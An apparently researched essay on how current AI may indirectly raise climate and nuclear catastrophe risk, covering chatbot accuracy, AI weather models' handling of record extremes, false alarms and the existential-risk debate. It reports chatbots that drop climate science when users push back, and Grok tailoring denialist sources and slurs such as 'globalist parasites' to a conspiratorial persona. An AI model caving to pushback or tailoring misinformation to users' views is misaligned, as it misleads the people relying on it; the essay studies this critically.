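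Five models answered questions in all 13 languages. They averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but scored 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. They gave wrong answers almost twice as often in Swahili as in English. Many people who speak the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where climate change already does serious harm.

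According to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, a multilingual model's accuracy in each language depends on how much good text it learned from in that language. Such models do not necessarily reason in one language and then translate the answer. The gap between English and Swahili was under three points in the most consistent model and over 16 in the weakest, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language.

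Nearly half the questions got different answers from the same model in different languages. If that includes every question on which even one language differed, the figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an independent 5% chance of a stray answer in each of the 13 languages would produce a disagreement on about 49% of questions.

In a 2024 study described in AI World, Atkins and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about natural hazards in 191 countries and compared the answers with established risk indices. The answers broadly agreed with the indices on floods and cyclones, but less closely on droughts. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5.

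### Grok and AI search

A chatbot's owner can change its answers for every user at once, including users who never argue with it. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, drew criticism for its answers on the climate (The Daily Climate, *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*).

Later that year, *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, tested how chatbots responded to different kinds of user. The group's researchers posed as one user with conventional views and another with conspiratorial ones. Grok's answers described people attending the UN climate conference as "globalist parasites", according to The Nerve. ChatGPT also shared misleading claims, but warned the user when it recommended climate sceptics. According to Radio Free (2025), Meta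 AI recommended similar sources to both users, including official climate bodies. Two invented users are too few to rank the chatbots, but Meta AI's result shows that a chatbot can recommend sources to a conspiratorial user without tailoring them to that user's views.

People can also use a chatbot's name to lend authority to a claim. AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) mentions a document, supposedly written by Grok 3, that wrongly dismissed the IPCC's climate models. A user can steer a model towards a conclusion and then present the output as impartial analysis.

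AI search can also mislead users by summarising bad sources. Haider (2024), in *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about *Climate: The Movie*, a film that denies mainstream climate science. Copilot called it a documentary with "a different perspective" and linked to the film and to a group that distributes it. Copilot was summarising real web pages, but many of the pages about such a film come from people who want to promote it. Summaries improved when a film or book had a Wikipedia page, which gave Copilot a critical source.

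Haider's searches are more than two years old, and today's search tools may judge sources better. New films and rumours remain difficult, though, because their promoters usually write about them before anyone has checked them.

### Cautious solutions

In July 2023, Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia put 14 prompts about nine environmental problems to two versions each of ChatGPT and Claude, collecting about 1,500 answers. t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude* reports that the chatbots favoured familiar measures such as emissions taxes and education, rarely mentioned the role of investors, and never mentioned degrowth, the deliberate reduction of production and consumption. The researchers feared that decision-makers who used chatbots would drift into a "dangerous incrementalism".

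Whether this is a bias depends partly on politics. An emissions tax may be familiar because there are good reasons for it, and a high enough tax would be a drastic measure. Omitting degrowth is a fault only if degrowth belongs on the list. Van der Ven's complaint about education is stronger because it concerns whether a measure works. In Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, he says that chatbots often recommend raising public awareness despite overwhelming evidence that this does not work.

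The chatbots in the study are old, but the newer version of each was as biased as the older one, and t3n got similar answers when it gave the prompts to Llama 3.2, a later open model. The study also examined answers to general questions. If a minister's staff asked for radical options, a chatbot would probably supply them. The risk is greater for someone who asks for "the best solutions" and assumes the list is complete.

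Vagueness may be a more practical problem than caution. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compared policy briefs by experts with briefs that language models wrote from the same scientific papers. On a paper about cutting fossil fuel subsidies, a small model, Gemma3-12B, advised governments to "build public support" and "prioritize durable reforms", which was not wrong but was too vague for an official to act on. The expert advised them to start with the most damaging fuels, especially coal, to invest in public transport and to choose measures that could survive political shocks.

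### Who relies on the answers

Ordinary users rely on chatbots for information. More than a third of British adults trust AI to summarise the news accurately, according to Sims in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. When the BBC and 22 other public broadcasters tested chatbots in 2025, they found problems in about 45% of answers about the news, most often with the sources. The share with serious errors had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC test that year. A voter is therefore more likely to get an accurate answer about how the greenhouse effect works than about what a government agreed to at last week's summit.

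There is much less evidence about officials' use of AI. The UNESCO and UCL report warns policymakers and researchers who use AI to develop climate policy to reconsider how far they rely on it, which implies that some already do. On the day the report was released, the conference's Turkish presidency launched the Antalya AI pledge, which encourages governments to make commitments on using AI for climate solutions. Officials will probably use AI more, but neither the warning nor the pledge shows how much they use it now. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that climate services, which advise organisations on preparing for the future climate, lag behind in adopting AI tools for decisions. It held a workshop with Britain's Met Office to learn what makes climate experts trust or distrust these tools.

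The IPCC could become the most influential user of AI as a source on climate change. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the panel will have to decide whether to use AI to find studies, to assess them and to communicate its reports. Finding studies is the safest of these uses, because the panel's authors can read whatever the software selects, although they might not notice what it missed. Assessing studies is riskier, since even the strongest models in the UNESCO and UCL test got about a quarter of the questions wrong when asked whether evidence supported a claim. But an AI error would have to get past the panel's many authors and the governments that approve its summary.

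A small environment ministry may have no climate modellers and little time, which makes a chatbot more useful to its staff and the chatbot's mistakes harder for them to catch. If a chatbot overestimated the combined effect of a tax and a subsidy, the ministry might promise emissions cuts that the two policies could not deliver, and the shortfall might not become clear for years.

That is a plausible way for a chatbot to worsen climate policy, but none of these studies documents a case. They measured models' answers, and nobody in them had to choose a policy. To show that a chatbot caused a bad decision, investigators would need to know what the officials asked, what the chatbot answered, who checked the answer and what the officials would have done without it. Governments could make this possible by keeping a record whenever staff use AI to prepare a policy. The UNESCO and UCL report recommends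 independent checks before governments use such systems in public services and education, and those checks should include how a system responds when a user says its answer is wrong.

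## AI weather and climate models under conditions they have not seen

Weather services use AI to forecast storms. The US National Hurricane Center began including a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Such models learn from past weather, but a warming climate brings unprecedented weather. If the models underestimate its severity, cities may build flood defences that are too small or order evacuations too late.

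### Equations and examples

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It starts from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell, then uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate the conditions a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the day of the forecast. These calculations require a supercomputer.

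A learned model replaces these equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup over physics-based models at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

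Learned models are often more accurate on ordinary days too. Physics-based models use simplified formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as turbulence near the ground, which causes systematic errors. A network can instead learn from data what usually happens. It still generally needs a physics-based system to estimate the current conditions from which its forecast starts.

Unprecedented weather is harder for a learned model to predict for two reasons. First, the model lacks examples to learn from, just as nuclear warning software lacks examples of real attacks. Second, patterns learned from cooler days may not hold at a temperature no one has recorded, although the laws of motion still do. Warming makes unprecedented heat more common. Hot records on land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, according to research cited in *Beyond the record* (Van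 Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026).

The other reason is that early learned models gave a single forecast, and their developers usually trained them to minimise its squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, and the local record is 42°C. A model trained this way would forecast 40°C and so predict no record, although the chance of one is 50%. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues mathematically that this tendency to predict the average depends on the training data and on what training rewards, not on the design of the network.

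### Hiding the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of the model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when the tropics contained a cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

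The control version forecast these storms fairly well, but the version trained without strong storms did not. It predicted that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would reach only about Category 3. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The two versions were about equally accurate on everyday weather, so a test of average accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

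The experiment was a harsher test than real forecasting. Weather services don't use models trained only on weak storms, and the next record-breaking cyclone will probably exceed past ones by much less than a Category 5 storm exceeds a Category 2. The model also did much better when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, because it could apply what it had learned from cyclones in another.

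That ability may explain how two learned models predicted heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km by 100 km area around the city. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm, while a third learned model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that similar storms elsewhere in the training data had brought as much rain or more, and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

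Learned models may therefore forecast adequately when warming brings one region weather that another already has. The greater danger is an event stronger than any similar one anywhere in their training data.

### Do learned models miss records?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of local weather records around the world. Earlier studies of single events had disagreed about how well learned models forecast extremes. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that these models forecast a North American winter storm in 2021 well but did worse than a physics-based model on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

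They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point went beyond anything in the same month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although one hot spell could produce many heat records at neighbouring points. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

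The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extreme. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

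Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. They point out that HRES simulates one possible future, while the learned models in the test predicted an average of many. If researchers look only at days that broke a record, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too mild. Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid this by also examining cases in which both forecasts predicted a record, and found similar results. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, which forecast was more accurate on temperature depended on the dataset they used as the truth.

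A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a record, the estimated chance is 20%. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat over land in 2022 (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). The score in the last column of the table penalises both missed records and false alarms.

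| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in predicting records three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, with a routine statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% |

The learned ensembles clearly beat the uncorrected physics-based one. A simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, but made it predict records about 40% more often than they happened. Every model did worse when checked against weather station measurements. About half of station records were above every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with just over 60% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are unavoidable because the models predict averages over areas many kilometres wide.

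Van Velthoven and colleagues examined conditions further beyond the old records. In two-day forecasts, four learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat above the record, and 55% to 62% better for heat far above it. Much of the larger gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted heat far above the record about eight times too often. Heat that extreme was observed in only 28 cases, and in those WeatherNext 2 was about 18% less accurate than the physics-based ensemble. Results for cold generally favoured the learned models, while results for wind were mixed.

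The newest learned ensembles therefore don't fail at record heat in general, as earlier results had suggested they might. It is still uncertain whether they fail at temperatures far above the record, and 28 cases are too few to tell. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that this is hard to test because the usual method checks predictions against held-back data, and there is hardly any data on the events that matter most.

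### Hurricanes

Learned models have improved forecasts of where cyclones will go more than forecasts of how strong they will be. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

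Better data can reduce this weakness. Global weather datasets are too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds, so Google DeepMind also trained a specialised model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. This gives about 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy. The model also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American physics-based model.

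In October 2026, Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One storm proves little, and other learned models may do worse, as the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry has stressed. For example, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a typhoon made a rare sudden turn.

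Combining the two kinds of model works well because they make different mistakes. Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of several models that American forecasters use. This reduced position errors by 28% on average and wind strength errors by 6%. The existing average predicted wind strength better than the learned model alone did at longer forecast ranges.

Researchers can also combine physics and machine learning in one model, by replacing parts of a physics-based model with a neural network or by training a network to obey physical laws. Zhang and colleagues recommend both, along with training on simulated extremes. Enforcing physical laws may not be enough, however. Sun and colleagues found that winds near the centre of FourCastNet's storms did not balance the pressure as they do in real cyclones, both in the version that predicted strong storms fairly well and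 in the one that did not.

### Projections for coming decades

A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere, and forecasters learn within days whether it was right. A climate projection estimates how often heatwaves or floods will occur over decades if emissions follow a certain path, and nobody can check a projection for 2080 until then.

Climate emulators are learned models. Some estimate how a physics-based climate model would respond to given emissions. Others simulate many years of weather so that researchers can count the extremes. Because emulators are fast, planners can compare many emissions paths, or simulate enough years for a once-a-century flood to appear many times. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an emulator to help a physics-based climate model find rare extremes.

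Researchers can train an emulator on simulations of a world much hotter than today's, but the emulator then inherits the errors of the model that produced the simulations. Testing it on simulations held back from training shows how well it reproduces that model, but not whether the model is right.

Researchers can also hold back recent years from training and test a model on them. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports such a test, in which emulators trained on 1850 to 2014 were tested on the faster warming of 2015 to 2023. Large general-purpose models were very accurate, but their performance changed proportionally more in the new conditions than that of simpler networks. The emulator that best reproduces past climate may therefore not be the safest choice for projecting future warming. Nine years of further warming is also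 a mild test compared with projecting the rest of the century.

### From an underestimate to a flood

Suppose a city wants storm drains that overflow only once a century on average. The true once-a-century storm brings 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, but an emulator estimates 46 mm because its training data contain no comparable storm. Engineers build for 46 mm, which storms exceed once every 30 years on average. The chance of at least one overflow in 50 years, 1 − (1 − yearly chance)⁵⁰, is then about 82% instead of the intended 39%.

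| Drains built for | Yearly chance of overflow | Chance of at least one overflow in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mm | 1% | 39% |
| 46 mm | 3.3% | 82% |

When the 60 mm storm comes, the drains cannot carry 14 mm of the rain, which is 1.4 million cubic metres of water over a city of 100 square kilometres. City officials would not discover the error until the drains overflowed, and even then they might attribute the flooding to bad luck.

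These numbers are invented, and engineers usually add a safety margin. Without the emulator, the city might have built even smaller drains if it had relied on a local record like Dubai's, in which the heaviest rain was 33 mm. An emulator that underestimates extremes can still improve a decision if the alternative is a short record, but it makes the decision worse if it replaces a better physics-based estimate.

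An evacuation can go wrong much faster. Suppose an official plans to clear the beachfront for a Category 3 hurricane and a much larger area for a Category 5. If the forecast resembles the one for Hurricane Lee in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the official will clear only the beachfront. Once the storm strengthens, there may be too little time to evacuate the rest of the larger area. The official could not have known from the forecast that the model was outside its training record.

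### What cheap forecasts make possible

Speed also helps forecasters prepare for unlikely disasters. The smallest chance above zero that an ensemble of 50 forecasts can show is 2%, when only one of them predicts the event. A hospital might want to protect its generators even if the chance of a destructive wind is one in a thousand. WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 forecasts in minutes. Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead for users whose precautions cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent.

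Planners can also study plausible storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly changed the starting conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but with a lower central pressure. A city could test its emergency plans against such a storm without knowing exactly how likely it is.

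Countries without a supercomputer may gain the most from AI weather models. Wessel and colleagues note that an AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, although a weather service would still need data on current conditions from elsewhere. Google has published its cyclone forecasts since June 2025, and forecast centres outside the United States also use them. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, so an extra day's warning could save many lives if it reaches the people at risk.

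The benefits may be uneven across regions. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the learned models' advantage in predicting extreme heat was among the smallest in Africa, where many countries have few other forecasts to rely on. Even there, the learned models did better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

### Has a decision gone wrong?

None of these studies documents a harmful decision caused by a learned weather or climate model. A blizzard in the northeastern United States in February 2026 shows how one might happen. Simon's *AI and weather forecasts* (2026) reports that the main American physics-based model predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while learned models gave less certain forecasts. The storm left 20 inches of snow in New York's Central Park. Simon does not report that anyone acted late, and forecasters also had the physics-based forecast.

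That protection would disappear if governments stopped paying for physics-based models because learned ones were cheaper and better on average. Running several learned models would not fully replace that protection. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had trained on the same data. If all of them underestimated a storm, their agreement could make forecasters wrongly confident in the forecast.

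## How much AI changes the overall risk

The mechanisms described so far can all make a catastrophe more likely, but for most of them there is also evidence that AI helps. Whether AI adds to the danger overall depends on its net effect:

net effect = chance of catastrophe with AI as people actually use it − chance of catastrophe without it.

AI raises the overall risk of a catastrophe only if it makes the catastrophe more likely on balance, which a list of harms alone cannot show. Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible futures, AI causes a nuclear war in five that would otherwise have stayed peaceful and prevents a nuclear war in eight others. A researcher could describe all five wars correctly and still be wrong to conclude that AI had raised the risk, because there would be three fewer wars.

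Harms are also easier to document than benefits. If software contributes to a mistaken attack, investigators will look for the cause, but nobody will write about a war that software prevented by discarding a false alarm before any officer saw it.

An estimate of how much AI changes the risk should compare people using AI with the same people using older tools. Almost any real use of AI would look harmful compared with the best possible use, and good compared with having no warning system or no news at all.

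### Fewer false alarms, more trust in each

For false warnings, a simple formula captures the trade-off:

expected mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one.

AI could reduce the number of false alarms but could also raise the chance that leaders act on one. In Tao's experiment, 8.8% of participants launched a pre-emptive strike without AI, and 31.4% did so on the advice of a trusted but mistaken AI, about 3.6 times as many. If that ratio held for leaders, AI would have to eliminate more than about 72% of false alarms to lower the risk.

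The table uses two invented numbers for the risk without AI: one false alarm a year reaches leaders, and they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on it.

| Case | False alarms per year | Chance that leaders act on one | Expected mistaken launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI halves false alarms | 0.5 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| AI cuts them 3.6 times | 0.28 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
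| AI cuts them tenfold | 0.1 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 0.36 in 10,000 |

The effect on risk also depends on which false alarms the AI removes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 false alarms come in calm times, when leaders would act on one in 100,000, and five come during a severe crisis, when they would act on one in 100. The five crisis alarms then account for about 98% of the risk. If AI removed all the calm-time alarms but none of the crisis alarms, and leaders became 3.6 times as likely to act on an alarm, the risk would rise to about 3.5 times its original level, even with a twentieth as many false alarms.

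The figure of 3.6 is far too uncertain to apply to real leaders. Tao's two groups had about 35 people each, so a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 12. The participants were also deciding whether to strike North Korea first, in an exercise with no consequences. A president who receives a warning of a Russian attack, by contrast, has advisers, other sources of information and a strong reason to fear retaliation.

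Even if measured perfectly, that ratio would describe only the cases in which the AI is wrong. When the AI correctly identifies an alarm as false, a leader who trusts it becomes less likely to launch. Showing people the AI's failures during training might also prevent most of the harm from trusting it. A military could estimate both parts of the formula in its own exercises by counting how many false alarms the software catches under crisis conditions and recording how officers respond to the rest.

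The formula also leaves out other routes to war, such as a fabricated video or escalatory advice from a language model. One AI system could make early warning safer while another makes a crisis more likely.

### What a five-year delay would add

The best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming. Suppose that AI-driven misinformation and bad advice kept emissions at today's level for five years, and that governments then followed the same path to net zero they would otherwise have started now. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. All the emissions on that path would still happen, but five years later, so the extra carbon dioxide would equal five years of emissions at the current rate.

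At 42 billion tonnes a year, a five-year delay adds 210 billion tonnes of CO2 and about 0.09 °C of warming. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives slightly higher totals of 42.8 billion tonnes for 2025 and a projected 43.3 billion for 2026, including emissions from deforestation. With the 2026 figure, the delay adds about 0.10 °C. The warming per tonne is less certain. Across the IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C per trillion tonnes, the delay adds 0.06 to 0.14 °C.

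An extra 0.1 °C of warming would not by itself make a manageable climate catastrophic, but a small shift in the average can have a larger proportional effect on extreme outcomes. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the new scenario closest to current policies leads to 2.9 °C of warming in 2100. If eventual warming follows a bell curve centred on 2.9 °C, with about two-thirds of outcomes between 2.3 and 3.5 °C, moving the whole curve up by 0.1 °C raises the chance of exceeding 4 °C from about 3.3% to 4.8%. The width of the curve is an assumption, and a different shape would give a different result, but the delay would increase the chance of extreme warming by a much larger proportion than it increases warming itself.

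Five years is a generous assumption, though. None of the research on feeds, chatbots or fake letters shows AI delaying global climate policy by even one year. A one-year delay would add about 0.02 °C of warming. Much of what drives emissions also has little to do with what the public believes about climate science. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026 because of the growth of solar and wind power and the war with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. AI could also help people cut emissions faster, and each year gained would avoid about the same amount of warming as a year's delay adds.

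### Biases that need no AI

People can be badly inconsistent about nuclear weapons even without AI. Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. In the main version, participants chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the war continued and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

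The share of participants who preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people rose from 13.8% when the scenario did not mention troop deaths to 50% when it predicted 40,000 of them. This 3.6-fold increase matches the effect of the trusted AI in Tao's experiment, although some of it may reflect considered judgement, since saving 40,000 lives is a stronger reason to act than ending political tension. The participants' response to Iranian deaths is harder to defend, because when no more than 1,000 American lives were at stake, support for the strike was about the same whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

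Support for a strike also depended on which options people were given. Among people first shown only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% supported it. When the researchers added the smaller strike, 40.0% chose one of the two. Some participants described the smaller strike as a bargain or a lesser evil. Among people first shown only the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6% to 32.2%.

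Leaving out the option not to launch can have a similar effect. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes an experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner in which more people chose not to launch when the list of options explicitly included that choice. Weiner wants advisers to present that option to a president as prominently as any strike.

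Software could make sure every list includes that option, which a tired staff officer might forget. But a language model could introduce a "limited" strike that nobody had been considering, and so make nuclear use more attractive. Replacing the officer with a model wouldn't remove the effect of framing, since models also change their recommendations when the wording changes.

Presidents may be less suggestible than survey participants. Slovic and colleagues note that American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam despite heavy losses. Their survey therefore probably exaggerates how readily a president would order a strike, but it is still evidence that decisions could be unsound even without AI.

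### Forecasting contests and unprecedented crises

AI could offset some human bias if it judged events better than people do. In forecasting contests, it has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed by 12 points, so a government would need to choose its forecasting software carefully.

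In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier contests, on the institute's own test. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. If AI now matches superforecasters, it may well forecast better than many of the people who advise governments.

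These contests include questions about conflict. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of whether the United States will attack Iran. A leader's staff could use similar AI systems to estimate the chance of an attack before any alarm, and a better estimate could keep the leader from believing a false alarm.

But contests are a poor measure of accuracy on very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1 in 100 chance, and another gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens, so the contest may not show which forecaster is better. Yet in the earlier example of a warning system, an alarm would be 91% likely to be real if the chance of attack that day was 1 in 100, and only 50% likely if it was 1 in 1,000.

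Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. War may often follow when a country puts its nuclear forces on alert, because leaders order alerts when war is already likely. A forecaster could correctly say that war is more likely if there is an alert, even if the alert itself makes war less likely by deterring the enemy. A leader deciding whether to order an alert needs an estimate of how the alert would change the chance of war.

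In a sudden crisis, the news an AI forecaster reads would be less reliable, and an enemy might plant false reports to influence it. Human advisers would face the same problems and, like the AI, have no experience of nuclear war to learn from. The AI might therefore do as well as they would, but its success in ordinary forecasting contests is weak evidence of that.

### What one in a thousand means

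In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that nuclear war and climate change each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Ord's estimates of about 1 in 10 for AI that escapes human control and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. Ord's figures are judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

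If present-day AI raised the existential risk from nuclear war by a fifth, it would add 1 in 5,000 to the risk over a century, using Ord's estimate. That increase would be twice the total natural risk, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, but only one five-hundredth of his estimate of the risk from AI that escapes human control. A researcher choosing what to work on could reasonably consider it large or small, depending on the comparison.

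How long the effect lasts also matters. Nuclear war is what McAleese calls a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. If AI doubled the yearly risk for ten years, until militaries fixed the problem, it would raise the total risk over a century by about 10%. A mistake in climate policy has longer effects, because the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere after the policy has changed.

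Research on nuclear winter suggests that a nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These totals depend heavily on how much soot rises into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would send up much less soot than the 2022 estimate assumes.

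Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Nuclear winter research is therefore much stronger evidence that a nuclear war could be the worst event in history than that humanity would never recover. Recovery would depend on whether the survivors could keep farming, governing themselves and passing on knowledge, which a model of crops and sunlight cannot predict.

For climate change, the most extreme emissions now look less likely than they did when Ord wrote. Carbon Brief reports that the highest of the new scenarios for climate research leads to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, down from 4.7 °C in the previous set. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that recent emissions have followed a middle path, renewable energy has become cheaper and governments have introduced some climate policies. It adds that warming above 4 °C remains possible because the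 climate may respond more strongly than expected. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had done too little research on such extreme outcomes, including how warming might contribute to wars or the collapse of societies.

### The dispute over the word "existential"

People who call AI's indirect effects an existential risk factor often say that researchers have neglected them. McAleese wrote in 2022 that existing AI was not a major source of existential risk because it could not carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. That argument covers only what AI might do by itself, not how it might influence a general or a voter. Researchers neglect these effects less today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, list an accumulation of AI-driven disruptions as one of five catastrophic risks. Neglect is a good reason to investigate a danger, because early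 work may reveal a lot, but it is not evidence that the danger is large.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. They mainly criticize the fear of a rogue superintelligence. They accept that AI in nuclear weapons systems could kill millions, and think this is more likely with flawed AI than with superintelligent AI. They therefore want much of the same work as people who worry about indirect risk, and disagree with them mainly about how to justify it.

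That disagreement matters when someone argues from the size of the stakes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that even a small reduction in a very unlikely existential risk can be extremely valuable, because so much would be lost. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment, however unlikely, outweighs every other consideration. The comparison is fair when nobody can say whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. It is less convincing for nuclear war, since false alarms have already happened and thousands of weapons exist.

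Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that language about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less concerned about those harms. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't show whether such language diverts research money or lawmakers' attention.

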